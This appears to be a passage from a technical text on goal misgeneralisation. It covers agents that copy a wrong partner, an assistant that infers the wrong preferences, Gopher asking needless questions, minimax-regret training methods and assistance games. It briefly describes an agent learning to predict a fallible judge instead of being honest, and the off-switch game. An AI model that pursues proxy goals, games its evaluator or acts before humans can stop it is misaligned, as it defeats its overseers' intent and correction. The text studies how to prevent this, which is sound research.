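The agent has a recurrent network, so it can remember a route. To encourage it to do so, Bhoopchand and colleagues made the partner disappear and reappear at random during training episodes, a technique they call *expert dropout*. They also trained the network to predict the partner's position so that it would learn to attend to the partner.

In a small, empty world with four spheres, training went through four phases. The agent learned to move around, then to follow the partner, and then to remember the route after the partner had gone. Finally, it learned to work out the order by trial and error, and went round more efficiently than the bot. Bhoopchand and colleagues distinguish these phases with a measure of *cultural transmission*,

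$$\mathrm{CT}=\frac12\,\frac{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}+\frac12\,\frac{A_{\text{half}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}.$$

Here $E$ is the partner's score, and the three $A$ terms are the agent's scores when the partner stays for the whole episode, for the first half, or not at all. An agent that can only follow has a CT of about 0.75, and one that follows and remembers has a CT of about 1. An agent that scores as well alone as with the partner has a CT of 0.

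When the researchers removed the memory, the partner or the prediction task, the agents scored nothing. Those trained without a partner learned to avoid the spheres altogether.

For larger worlds with obstacles, the researchers used a curriculum that made the tasks harder when CT was high and easier when it was low. In a simple version that varied only the size of the world, the agent never reached the fourth phase. The curriculum kept supplying tasks in which the agent still needed its partner, so the agent had little opportunity to become independent.

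The final agent had good recall. After 900 steps with a partner, it kept scoring well alone for several more 900-step periods, although each of its training episodes had lasted only 1,800 steps. An agent trained with a partner that never left could not continue alone. The final agent could also learn from recordings of a human player, though all the recordings came from one member of the research team. In 1,000 trials, every full circuit the agent completed went in the direction its partner had shown, even though the opposite direction would have earned the same reward.

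The agent also kept repeating a wrong route after the partner had demonstrated it and left. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), an earlier account of the same system, describes another case, in which the partner took the right route for 900 steps and then switched to a wrong one. The agent followed, even though it had already earned rewards for the right route. Both examples are single episodes, so they do not show how often this happens.

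### What the misleading partner cost

Shah and colleagues tested the same agent more systematically, with 100 random seeds in worlds with obstacles and five spheres. The agent's partner stayed for the whole episode. When the partner was the usual expert, the agent did about as well as the expert. When the partner was an "anti-expert", which always went to an incorrect sphere next, the agent kept following it and scored far worse than a random policy. Doing nothing or acting randomly would usually have earned 0 or 1.

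The scoring rules allow a rough estimate of the loss. In a flat world of the same size with five spheres, the expert bot averaged 23.5 points. If an agent followed an anti-expert into spheres that many times, it would earn 1 point for the first visit and lose 1 for each later visit, ending at about −21.5. Obstacles would slow both partners down, so the real difference was probably smaller.

The agent's rewards contained enough information to prevent most of this loss. Suppose an anti-expert leads the agent through four different spheres, A, B, C and D, and the fifth sphere is E. The five spheres have 12 possible circular orders if direction doesn't matter, and each penalty shows that two spheres are not neighbours in the correct order.

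| Sphere entered | Reward | Orders still possible |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 12 |
| B | −1 | 6 |
| C | −1 | 2 |
| D | −1 | 1 |

After the second penalty, B's neighbours must be D and E, because A and C are ruled out. The third penalty rules out C and D as neighbours, which leaves only the order A, C, E, B, D. An agent that knew the rules and remembered its rewards could therefore leave the partner after three penalties and earn 1 point from every later sphere. If it entered the same number of spheres, it would finish with about 17.5 points instead of −21.5.

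Some of this difference may not count as goal misgeneralisation, because Shah and colleagues' definition excludes failures of capability. The agent could visit spheres in the right order when someone showed it the order, but Bhoopchand and colleagues report that it could not solve the task without a partner, so it may have lacked the skill to find the order by itself. However, it could have avoided a large negative score just by standing still. The points it lost by following its partner therefore clearly reflect a wrong goal, while its failure to earn points by exploring may partly reflect a missing skill.

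### Why the penalties had no effect

In training, whenever the partner was present, following it led the agent to visit the spheres in the right order. When the partner was absent, repeating its route became the proxy for the intended goal. Expert dropout trained the agent to remember the route instead of only following the partner, but the partner's route was always the right one, so training gave the agent no reason to doubt the route it remembered.

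The reward input did not help because the agent never had to use it to judge a partner. An agent that followed closely received few penalties, and none because the partner was wrong. When the agent entered the wrong sphere by mistake, the best response was usually to return to the partner. Training may therefore have taught the agent to follow more closely after a penalty, although neither group of researchers tested this.

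Bayes' rule shows how much depends on the partners in training. Suppose a share $\delta$ of them are wrong, and an agent following a good partner still enters a wrong sphere by accident 5% of the time. After $k$ penalties in a row, the probability that the partner is wrong is

$$P(\text{wrong partner}\mid k\text{ penalties})=\frac{\delta}{\delta+(1-\delta)\,0.05^{k}}.$$

With $\delta=0.01$, this rises from 0.17 after one penalty to 0.80 after two and 0.99 after three, but with $\delta=0$ it stays at zero however many penalties follow. An agent that had learned perfectly from its training episodes would have had no reason to leave the anti-expert, so a better memory or a more powerful optimiser would not have been enough.

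The network's design was probably not the obstacle. In the small world, an agent with the same kind of memory learned to find the order by trial and error, which it could hardly have done without using its rewards. It is less clear what the final agent did with its rewards. Bhoopchand and colleagues found a unit in its memory that became active whenever the agent was inside a sphere, whether or not it had earned a reward. Other units might still have recorded the reward. Probing the agent's memory for the most recent reward could test this. Editing that information while the agent followed an anti-expert would show whether it affected the agent's route.

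### Training episodes that could separate the two goals

Bhoopchand and colleagues call the agent's behaviour unsurprising because it had encountered only near-perfect experts. They propose training with noisy experts and experts with different objectives, so the agent learns when to rely on its partner and when to explore. The analysis above suggests a more specific set of training episodes, but this is an inference from the experiments, and neither group tested it.

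| Partner in the training episode | Result of copying the partner | Better behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Right throughout | Reward | Follow and remember |
| Wrong throughout | Penalties | Leave after a few penalties and look for the right order |
| Right at first, then wrong | Reward, then penalties | Keep to the order that earned rewards |
| Wrong at first, then absent | Penalties, even when alone | Discard the remembered route and look for the right order |

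Even a few such episodes could matter, because an agent loses so many points by copying a wrong partner. On the rough figures above, an agent that stopped following an anti-expert after three penalties would gain 39 points in that episode. If 1% of training episodes had an anti-expert, this would raise the agent's average return by about 0.4 points.

Wrong partners should look and move like right ones. If the wrong ones were always slower, for example, the agent could learn to ignore slow partners and would still follow a fast one that was wrong. The wrong partners also need to differ from each other. With five spheres, an anti-expert's route reveals the right order, because the spheres it never visits in succession are neighbours in that order. An agent trained only with anti-experts and perfect experts might learn to reverse a wrong partner's choices, which would fail with a partner that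 chose at random.

The agent must also be able to find the order alone. Otherwise, it would gain little from leaving a wrong partner beyond avoiding further penalties. Some training episodes should therefore have no partner, starting in worlds small enough for trial and error to succeed. Finally, the agent must still receive its rewards in deployment. Without them, no policy could reliably detect a wrong partner that moves just like a right one, because the agent would have no evidence that the partner is wrong.

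### When past choices leave preferences open

An assistant that learns from a person's choices faces a similar problem, even if the person always chooses well. In the flight-booking example from Shah and colleagues, the assistant observes two bookings by a traveller called Alice:

| Booking | Alice chose | Alice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First | Direct night flight, price 7 | One-stop night flight, price 4; one-stop day flight, price 8 |
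| Second | Direct night flight, price 8 | One-stop night flight, price 5; one-stop day flight, price 7 |

The assistant looks for weights $\theta$ on cost, stops and night travel under which Alice's choices score at least as well as the flights she rejected. These bookings imply only that

$$\theta_{\text{stops}}\le3\theta_{\text{cost}},\qquad \theta_{\text{stops}}\le\theta_{\text{night}}-\theta_{\text{cost}},\qquad \theta_{\text{stops}}\le\theta_{\text{night}}+\theta_{\text{cost}}.$$

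All three conditions hold if Alice dislikes stops strongly enough, almost regardless of her views on price and night travel. Her real weights are −1 for cost, −5 for stops and −3 for night travel. The assistant happened to learn 1, −5 and 2, which fit the bookings equally well. Among direct flights, those weights score expensive night flights highest, and in the test the assistant booked the flight Alice would have liked least.

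To correct the mistake, the agent would need to see Alice choose between direct flights that differed in price or time of day. More bookings of the same kind would not help. The sphere agent would likewise need to meet a partner that was wrong. Shah and colleagues note that training always leaves many features of the world fixed, and that a learned goal may depend on any of them. They imagine a scheduling assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic that Alice met her friends in restaurants. During the pandemic, it keeps trying to book restaurants even after she asks for a video call.

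### Gopher's needless questions

A language model can infer a goal from examples without further training. In *few-shot prompting*, the user puts several worked examples in the model's input, followed by a new case. The model has to work out what the examples have in common.

Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example conversations about simple sums such as $j+o-6$. In each example, the computer asked for the values of exactly two unknown letters and then gave the answer. Gopher then had to continue new conversations about sums with zero to three unknowns. For each number of unknowns, the researchers generated 100 random prompts and measured how likely Gopher was to ask a question or give an answer at each point.

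Gopher handled one and three unknowns correctly, asking for each value before answering. But Shah and colleagues report that it always asked at least one question before answering, even when there were no unknowns. Given $6+2$, for example, it asked what 6 was, and after the user replied "6", it correctly answered 8.

At least three rules fit the ten examples:

| Rule | No unknowns | One | Two | Three |
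|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for each unknown, then answer | 0 questions | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Always ask two questions | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ask for each unknown, but always ask at least once | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The tests with one and three unknowns rule out the second rule as a description of Gopher's behaviour. Only sums without unknowns can distinguish the intended rule from the third one, which Gopher followed. If we treat the model as weighing possible rules $R$ against examples $e_1,\dots,e_{10}$, then

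$$P(R\mid e_1,\dots,e_{10})\propto P(R)\prod_{i=1}^{10}P(e_i\mid R).$$

If all three rules make the examples equally likely, the examples cannot change the rules' relative probabilities. A hundred more sums with two unknowns would not change them either, but one example in which the computer answered $6+2$ immediately would rule out both unintended rules.

Gopher's prompt began by describing a computer that asks for the values of "any unknown variables" and gives the answer once it knows them all. Read literally, this means that the computer should answer a sum without unknowns straight away. The model's input therefore included the intended rule, just as the CoinRun agent's input includes the coin, and only the examples left the rule ambiguous. The failure also concerns when to ask rather than skill at arithmetic. In the published sample conversations, Gopher answered all three sums without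 unknowns correctly after its needless question, but got all three sums with three unknowns wrong after asking the right questions.

Gopher dates from 2021, so its behaviour is weak evidence about current models. In Menon and colleagues' more recent trading experiments, some models kept following a record of past trades after the system prompt had changed. That record was much like a set of examples, but it contradicted the new instruction, whereas Gopher's examples agreed with its instruction and did not cover one kind of case. A closer test of a current model would use examples that all share an incidental feature, remove that feature from the new case, and compare the model's behaviour with and without a written statement of the goal.

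## Training methods that expose the proxy

A few extra examples might have corrected Gopher and the sphere-visiting agent, but someone has to notice a proxy before adding examples that expose it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study training methods that search for such examples automatically, so no one has to identify the proxy first. These methods have a strong guarantee when the agent can observe its goal, and a weaker one when the goal is hidden.

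### Why a good average is not enough

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call it a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift* when the share of distinguishing levels rises from a small $\alpha$ in training to a large $\beta$ in deployment. The other levels are non-distinguishing. As before, $C$ is the margin of regret that makes a level distinguishing, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance of ordinary training. Returns lie between 0 and 1.

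Theorem 1 concerns this kind of training. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, there is a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and satisfies both

$$V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{train}})\ge\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{train}})-\varepsilon,\qquad V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})<\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})-\beta C.$$

The proof constructs a policy that is optimal for the proxy in every level but loses more than $C$ on the intended goal in distinguishing levels. The policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels, because whatever is best for the proxy there is also best for the intended goal. It can lose at most 1 in distinguishing levels, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$, which is within the tolerance. In deployment it loses more than $C$ in a share $\beta$ of levels.

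For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. The theorem shows only that training can end with such a mouse. Whether it does depends on which features the network learns most easily, and the theorem makes no assumption about that.

### Minimising the worst-case regret

Suppose instead that a program, the *adversary*, chooses the training levels so as to make the agent's regret as large as possible. Training then looks for the policy that does best against it:

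$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda}\mathrm{Reg}(\pi;\Lambda).$$

If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can choose mazes with the cheese far from the corner, so that the mouse trains mostly on mazes that would otherwise be rare.

According to Theorem 2, any policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum also earns within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return in deployment, however small $\alpha$ was. Since the agent observes the level, a single policy can be optimal in every level, so the minimum is zero and the policy's worst-case regret is at most $\varepsilon$. Its regret in deployment cannot be higher, because the adversary could have chosen the deployment distribution. For an agent that observes the level, regret is the same as lost return.

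Conversely, a policy that stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best return under every distribution of levels must be a minimax regret policy. If the adversary is imperfect and its levels produce up to $\eta$ less regret than the worst ones, the bound loosens only to $\varepsilon+\eta$.

It matters that the adversary looks for high regret and not just low return. An unsolvable maze gives a low return but has no regret, because even the best policy fails there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents against an adversary that minimised return, and it mostly chose mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. For most training distributions, about 80% of its stored levels were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary mazes with the cheese in the corner. The agents almost never earned a reward to learn from, so they performed badly even in ordinary mazes.

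### Three ways to choose training levels

*Domain randomisation* is the standard way of training on varied levels. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) used it in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* to train an object detector on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and the detector then located real objects to within 1.5 cm. In the mouse experiments, the training program repeatedly draws a batch of levels from a fixed distribution, runs the current policy in them and updates the policy with PPO. A level type that makes up 1% of the distribution makes up about 1% of the agent's experience.

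*Prioritised level replay* adds a memory for difficult levels. The mouse experiments use the version from *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021), which alternates between search and training cycles. In a search cycle, the program draws new levels, runs the policy in them without updating it, estimates the regret and stores the levels with the highest estimates. In a training cycle, it draws levels from the store, updates the policy on them and revises their estimates. The program doesn't update the policy in search cycles because training on random levels would reward policies that do well on average at the expense of the worst case. The paper's bound on this harm is proportional to the share of training on random levels.

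Replay can only reuse levels that the generator has already produced. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) introduced ACCEL, which also changes them. After each training cycle, ACCEL makes small random edits to the levels it has just used, such as adding or removing a wall. It then runs the policy in the edited levels without training it and stores the levels with high estimated regret. This works only if similar levels tend to have similar regret. If they do, editing one maze that exposes the proxy can produce many others that also expose it.

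Both replay and ACCEL need to estimate regret, which depends on the best achievable return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two estimates:

$$\hat{\mathrm{Reg}}_{\text{max}}=\text{highest return so far}-\text{current average return},$$

$$\hat{\mathrm{Reg}}_{\text{oracle}}=\text{best possible return}-\text{current average return}.$$

The first uses only the agent's own record in the level. The second uses a search algorithm to calculate the best possible return exactly, which is feasible in a small maze but rarely elsewhere.

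### The three gridworlds

The experiments used mazes of 13 by 13 squares. The agents could see everything in the maze, so none of the goals was hidden.

| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Usual training level | Distinguishing level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese in a random place |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately |
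| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0% and 100% as baselines. They then tested the agents on distinguishing levels only.

With domain randomisation, agents pursued the proxy until about 10% of training levels were distinguishing in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. For Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents, 2% was enough. With the published settings, a training run in Cheese in the Corner draws about 1.6 million levels. At a share of 1%, an agent therefore saw more than 15,000 mazes with the cheese placed at random and still learned to run to the corner.

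In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method prevented misgeneralisation when 1% of the generator's levels were distinguishing, and some did so at lower shares. The most powerful combination, ACCEL with exact regret, prevented it in all three environments at every share above zero. At 1 in 100,000, the generator would have supplied only about 16 distinguishing levels in a run of 1.6 million, so nearly all of the agent's useful experience must have come from replaying and editing a few mazes. The recorded shares are consistent with this, since the adversary nearly always trained the agent on many more distinguishing levels than the generator produced. Training took about twice the computing time, because search cycles use computation without updating the policy.

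Training for longer with domain randomisation is a poor substitute for regret-based methods. In Cheese on a Dish, when 1 in 1,000 levels distinguished the intended goal from the proxy, domain randomisation gradually overcame the proxy after 200 million steps. When such levels were rarer, 1.5 billion steps of domain randomisation did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

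The 1% threshold for Cheese on a Dish also depends on how the agent's input represents the dish. The dish's position appeared in six input channels and the cheese's in one, to make the proxy easier to learn. When both had one channel, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at small shares. Extra dish channels made domain randomisation much more prone to failure but had little effect on the regret-based methods. This fits the earlier evidence that networks favour easily extracted features, and means the thresholds should not be read as general constants.

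ACCEL's success also depends on what its edits can change. In the main experiments, the edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so no method could succeed when the generator produced no distinguishing levels. In an additional experiment, the edits could also move the cheese to a random place or swap the numbers of keys and chests. ACCEL then prevented the failure even when the generator produced no distinguishing levels. This required the designers to make the cheese's position editable, but not to identify the corner as a proxy.

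Maps of the resulting agents' performance in one maze layout, with the cheese in each possible position, show that some agents still missed it in certain positions.

### A bad estimate can hide the proxy

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the estimate based on past returns did worse than domain randomisation. Here the adversary did not increase the share of distinguishing levels, although it did elsewhere.

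This probably happens because an agent rarely does well by chance in a maze with only three chests. Suppose it could open all three for a return of about 3, but it wastes time on keys and has never opened more than one. If it now averages 0.9, its true regret is 2.1, but the estimate is only $1-0.9=0.1$. In a maze with ten chests, the same agent may have opened three once and now average 2.5, which gives an estimate of 0.5. The adversary then selects the maze with ten chests, where collecting keys is useful. The worse the agent has always done at the intended goal in a level, the less of its regret the estimate includes. ACCEL's edits make the problem worse by filling the store with variants of the wrong levels.

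Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect minimax training to improve as AI systems become more capable, since a more capable adversary should be better at finding rare levels with high regret. The Keys and Chests results suggest that the improvement also requires better regret estimates, because the poor estimate misled the more flexible adversary more than the less flexible one.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that current approximations of regret fail to identify challenging levels, and that its own measure, *maximised negative advantage*, identifies them better. Combined with a new level generator, this measure consistently outperformed existing methods, especially in larger environments. The method is designed to improve general performance on unfamiliar levels, so Keys and Chests would be a useful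 test of whether it also exposes proxies.

### What a hidden goal does to the guarantee

Theorem 2 depends on a single policy being able to act optimally in every level. A goal-blind policy can't do this at the junction, because it would have to turn left in one level and right in another that looks the same.

Theorem 3 extends the guarantee to a restricted set of policies $\Phi$, such as those that can't see where the food is. The regret in each level is now relative to the best policy in $\Phi$ for that level. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest worst-case regret satisfies

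$$V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})\ge\max_{\pi'\in\Phi}V(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})-\varepsilon-g,$$

where $g$ is the *irreducible regret gap*:

$$g=\min_{\pi\in\Phi}\max_{\Lambda}\mathrm{Reg}(\pi;\Lambda)-\min_{\pi\in\Phi}\mathrm{Reg}(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}).$$

The first term is the smallest worst-case regret that any policy in $\Phi$ can achieve, and the second is the irreducible regret in deployment. The proof again starts from the fact that regret in deployment cannot exceed worst-case regret. But the smallest worst-case regret is no longer zero, and only part of the regret in deployment is avoidable, so the bound on lost return includes the difference between the two terms.

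Suppose the agent visits the junction once, with no window or lamp, and turns left with probability $q$. Its regret is $1-q$ when the food is on the left and $q$ when it is on the right. The adversary puts the food on the side with the larger regret, so the agent minimises its worst-case regret by setting $q=0.5$. It then finds the food half the time, however often the food is on the left.

If the food is on the left in 90% of deployment episodes, the best goal-blind policy always turns left and earns 0.9, so the irreducible regret is 0.1. The coin-tossing agent's regret is 0.5, so the gap is $0.5-0.1=0.4$, which is what the agent loses by not always turning left.

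| Food on the left in deployment | Always left | Minimax regret policy | Best goal-blind policy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Minimax training removes the proxy here, since the agent no longer favours the left, but it can't replace the proxy with the intended behaviour. It raises the agent's return from 0.1 to 0.5 if the frequencies reverse, and lowers it from 0.9 to 0.5 if they don't. A designer who only wants the highest expected return has no reason to choose a coin flip, because one of the two fixed policies always does at least as well.

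Letting the agent observe the goal removes the gap. With a window or a correct label, one policy can find the food on both sides, so both terms of $g$ are zero and Theorem 3 reduces to Theorem 2. Minimax training also gives the agent a strong incentive to use the label, because an adversary that can set the side and the label together will exploit an agent that ignores it.

A partly reliable signal does not help in the same way. Suppose the agent can see a lamp that is right 95% of the time in deployment, but the adversary can set the lamp and the food separately. An agent that follows the lamp has a worst-case regret of 1, because the adversary can always make the lamp wrong. The minimax policy ignores the lamp and tosses a coin, which earns 0.5 on average in deployment, while following the lamp would earn 0.95.

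*Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) gives a general formula for the irreducible regret of a choice between two actions. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the actions' costs in the true situation, with positive part $\delta_+$ and negative part $\delta_-$. After a history $h$, the irreducible regret is

$$D(h)=\min\{\mathbb E_h[\delta_+],\ \mathbb E_h[\delta_-]\}.$$

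At the junction, this is $\min\{0.9,0.1\}=0.1$. It is zero only if the agent's history rules out one of the actions as strictly better, so an informative signal still leaves some regret unless it is conclusive.

### Keeping the hidden goal out of the adversary's hands

In practice, an adversary that controls a hidden goal can do more harm than the coin-tossing solution suggests. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) tested prioritised level replay in a game much like the junction. The agent crosses up to eight rooms and then eats an apple or a banana, without knowing which is correct. The apple is correct in 70% of levels and gives a reward of 3, while the banana is correct in 30% and gives 10. Always eating the banana is therefore best, with an average reward of 3.0 against 2.1 for always eating the apple.

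The exact minimax policy would eat the banana with probability $10/13$ and earn about 2.8, so in theory the adversary's control of the fruit should reduce reward only slightly. The trained agents did much worse. The regret-based curriculum kept changing which fruit was usually correct, which made learning harder, and its agents performed worst. Domain randomisation kept the right frequencies, but agents trained with it struggled to learn to get through the rooms.

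The solution let the adversary choose the rooms but sampled the correct fruit at the deployment frequencies. Agents trained this way learned to choose the banana and solved larger layouts. Jiang and colleagues note that the problem does not arise in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, where the agent observes its goal.

Fixing the frequencies is more restrictive when the hidden fact affects the whole episode, as with black ice on a racetrack. For that case, their method SAMPLR lets the adversary choose icy tracks, but calculates each training update as if unseen ice were as likely as it would be in deployment, given what the car has experienced so far. With ice on 40% of the track, far more than usual, SAMPLR agents scored 195 on average, against 95 for domain randomisation and 43 for ordinary replay. The SAMPLR agents also did well on tracks with the usual amount of ice.

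However, SAMPLR requires designers to know the deployment frequencies. At the windowless junction, training at 90% left would restore the "always left" policy. Designers can protect the agent against a reversal or optimise it for the expected frequencies, but without a goal signal they can't do both.

### When unsolvable uncertainty crowds out other learning

A hidden goal in some levels can also weaken training in levels where the goal is visible. Suppose some junctions have a window and others don't. The windowless junctions prevent the worst-case regret from falling below 0.5, whatever the agent does. An agent that finds the food in only half of the junctions with a window has a regret of 0.5 there too, so it already satisfies the minimax objective. The adversary then has no incentive to choose those junctions for further training.

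In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) mixed solvable mazes with junctions where the agent could not tell which way to turn. Even when it used exact regret values, prioritised level replay trained almost exclusively on the junctions and produced agents that did poorly in the mazes. They call this failure *regret stagnation*.

One proposed method solves a series of minimax problems. The first round is ordinary minimax regret. The designers then fix the agent's behaviour for every history possible in the levels the adversary used, and set those levels aside. In the next round, training minimises the worst-case regret in the remaining levels, changing only what the agent does after other histories. The rounds continue until no levels remain. The overall worst-case regret never rises, and each round can only reduce the worst regret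 among the levels not yet set aside.

Beukman and colleagues compared an approximate version, ReMiDi, with ordinary replay in a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. Some levels showed the agent the correct lever, while others hid it and had stakes ten times as high. When the lever was hidden, agents trained with either method found it about once in 64 tries, as expected from guessing. When it was visible, the ReMiDi agents always chose it, while the ordinary replay agents had hardly trained on such levels and failed. The researchers designed these tests to have high irreducible regret, and acknowledge that stagnation had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks.

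Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement of this kind to remedy the irreducible regret gap. It would work at junctions with a window, because the agent can tell them apart from the others and later rounds can teach it to go to the food. It cannot help at the windowless junction, because the adversary uses both sides there in the first round. The refinement therefore locks the agent into tossing a coin at that junction, and the gap of 0.4 remains.

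Some researchers replace regret with *learnability*. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) defines a level's learnability as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the agent succeeds in the level. Learnability is therefore highest for levels the agent solves half the time. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses this score to choose training levels, noting that exact regret is intractable in complex environments.

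Learnability looks less suitable for exposing proxies. If a mouse always misses cheese outside the corner, its success rate in those mazes is $p=0$, so the mazes score zero, like unsolvable ones. An agent that tosses a coin at the windowless junction has $p=0.5$, which gives the junction the highest possible score although the agent can learn nothing there. Mazes in which the mouse sometimes runs into the cheese by accident would still score above zero, so the method might work if such accidents are common enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability for this purpose.

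### What the designers still have to supply

Designers can use minimax training without knowing the proxy, but they must be able to create levels that expose it. Creating those levels is easy with a maze generator and harder for an agent that will work among people. Simulators and learned world models add to the situations available for training, but the adversary can only choose situations that these tools can represent. If every available level is non-distinguishing, designers need another approach, such as having the agent ask for help in unfamiliar situations.

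The reward must also be correct in the rare levels. In CoinRun, moving the coin helps only because the designers have decided that the coin matters, not the end of the level. Errors in rare levels are more dangerous with a regret-maximising adversary than with random levels. If a bug rewards the mouse for reaching the corner instead of the cheese in 1 maze in 1,000, a mouse that correctly goes to the cheese has high regret in that maze. The adversary will then select that maze repeatedly, and training will push the mouse back towards the corner.

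Friedl and colleagues prove that an agent trained on a fallible judge's evaluations may learn to predict the judge instead of being honest, even if every evaluation in training was correct. To expose this proxy, the training levels would have to include cases the judge gets wrong, and the designers would need another way to work out the right reward in those cases.

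## Agents that treat their goal as uncertain

If designers cannot create situations that expose a proxy goal, an agent could instead remain uncertain about its goal during deployment and take that uncertainty into account when it acts. It would keep a probability for each possible goal and ask someone when the answer would be useful enough to justify asking.

### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the best-known version of this idea, which later authors call an *assistance game*. A human and a robot act in the same environment. At the start, the environment draws a reward parameter $\theta$ from a distribution that both players know, but only the human observes its value. At every step, both earn the same reward,

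$$r_t=R(s_t,a_t^{H},a_t^{R};\theta),$$

where $s_t$ is the state and $a_t^H$ and $a_t^R$ are the two players' actions. The robot's score therefore depends on the human's actual goal, which the robot has to infer from what the human does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies uses only the current state and the robot's belief about $\theta$, so the robot can discard the rest of its history.

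In one example, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ anywhere between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta=0.49$. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers only that $\theta$ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, they are worth 1, but the robot infers that the human values both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more. Because the two share a reward, the human has a reason to teach the robot, even though no rule requires it.

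Once the human has stopped acting, the robot does best by maximising reward for the average $\theta$ under its belief. A robot that is 90% sure the food is on the left therefore turns left at the junction every time, just as a goal-blind policy does. The two differ when more information is available, such as from a helper standing at the junction in deployment. The robot can use its belief to calculate whether to ask. The goal-blind policy goes past without asking, because it acts as if the left end were its settled goal and need not represent the 10% chance that the food is elsewhere.

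### What an answer is worth

Let $b(g)$ be the agent's belief in goal $g$ and $R_g(a)$ the reward for action $a$ under that goal. The agent should value a correct answer at the difference between what it expects to earn with the answer and without it:

$$\sum_g b(g)\max_a R_g(a)-\max_a\sum_g b(g)R_g(a).$$

If an agent at the one-visit junction assigns probability $b$ to the goal being on the left, the answer is worth $1-\max(b,1-b)$. When $b=0.9$, the answer is worth 0.1, the same as the irreducible regret.

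If asking reduces its reward by 0.2, the agent doesn't ask, just as it didn't look through the window when looking carried the same penalty. If its belief is out of date because the frequencies have reversed, its expected reward is 0.1 instead of the 0.8 it would get by asking. The agent walks to the wrong end even though it has represented its uncertainty and acted on it correctly.

The agent does not doubt the frequencies themselves. If it gives probability $s$ to a reversal, its belief in the left is $0.9-0.8s$, and it should ask as soon as $s$ exceeds 0.125. Asking then lowers its expected reward by 0.1 if the frequencies have not changed and raises it by 0.7 if they have reversed. Training on the original frequencies alone gives the agent no reason to doubt them, so the designers have to supply that doubt.

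A similar calculation determines whether a robot lets a human switch it off. Suppose its plan is worth 1 to the human with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.4 on average, while waiting for a human who stops the plan exactly when it is bad is worth 0.9. If the human makes the wrong decision more than about 36% of the time, acting at once has the higher average value. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) explains that the robot's best choice in this *off-switch game* depends on both its uncertainty and the human's rationality.

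### Inferring the plan of a house

Early assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes one with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, set in a Minecraft-like world. A human builds a house from a plan that the assistant cannot see. Each correct placement or removal of a block by either player earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1. The researchers tested assistants with a simulated human on 1,000 episodes with new houses.

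| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Human building actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 |
| PPO with a recurrent network | 0.0% | 203 |
| PPO without recurrence, with adjusted rewards and an extra loss | 7.2% | 191 |
| AssistanceZero | 27.0% | 158 |

The PPO assistants could get information about the goal by watching the human work. But early in training most of the blocks they placed were wrong, so they learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates inference from action. Its network predicts the plan and the human's next move, and a search procedure uses both predictions to choose an action. The true plan is the training target for the plan prediction, but the network never receives it as an input. VariBAD's decoder similarly helped a network learn to infer its task.

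Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The players were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would break others. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, training language models in similar games, where a model that does not know the user's task would have an incentive to ask clarifying questions.

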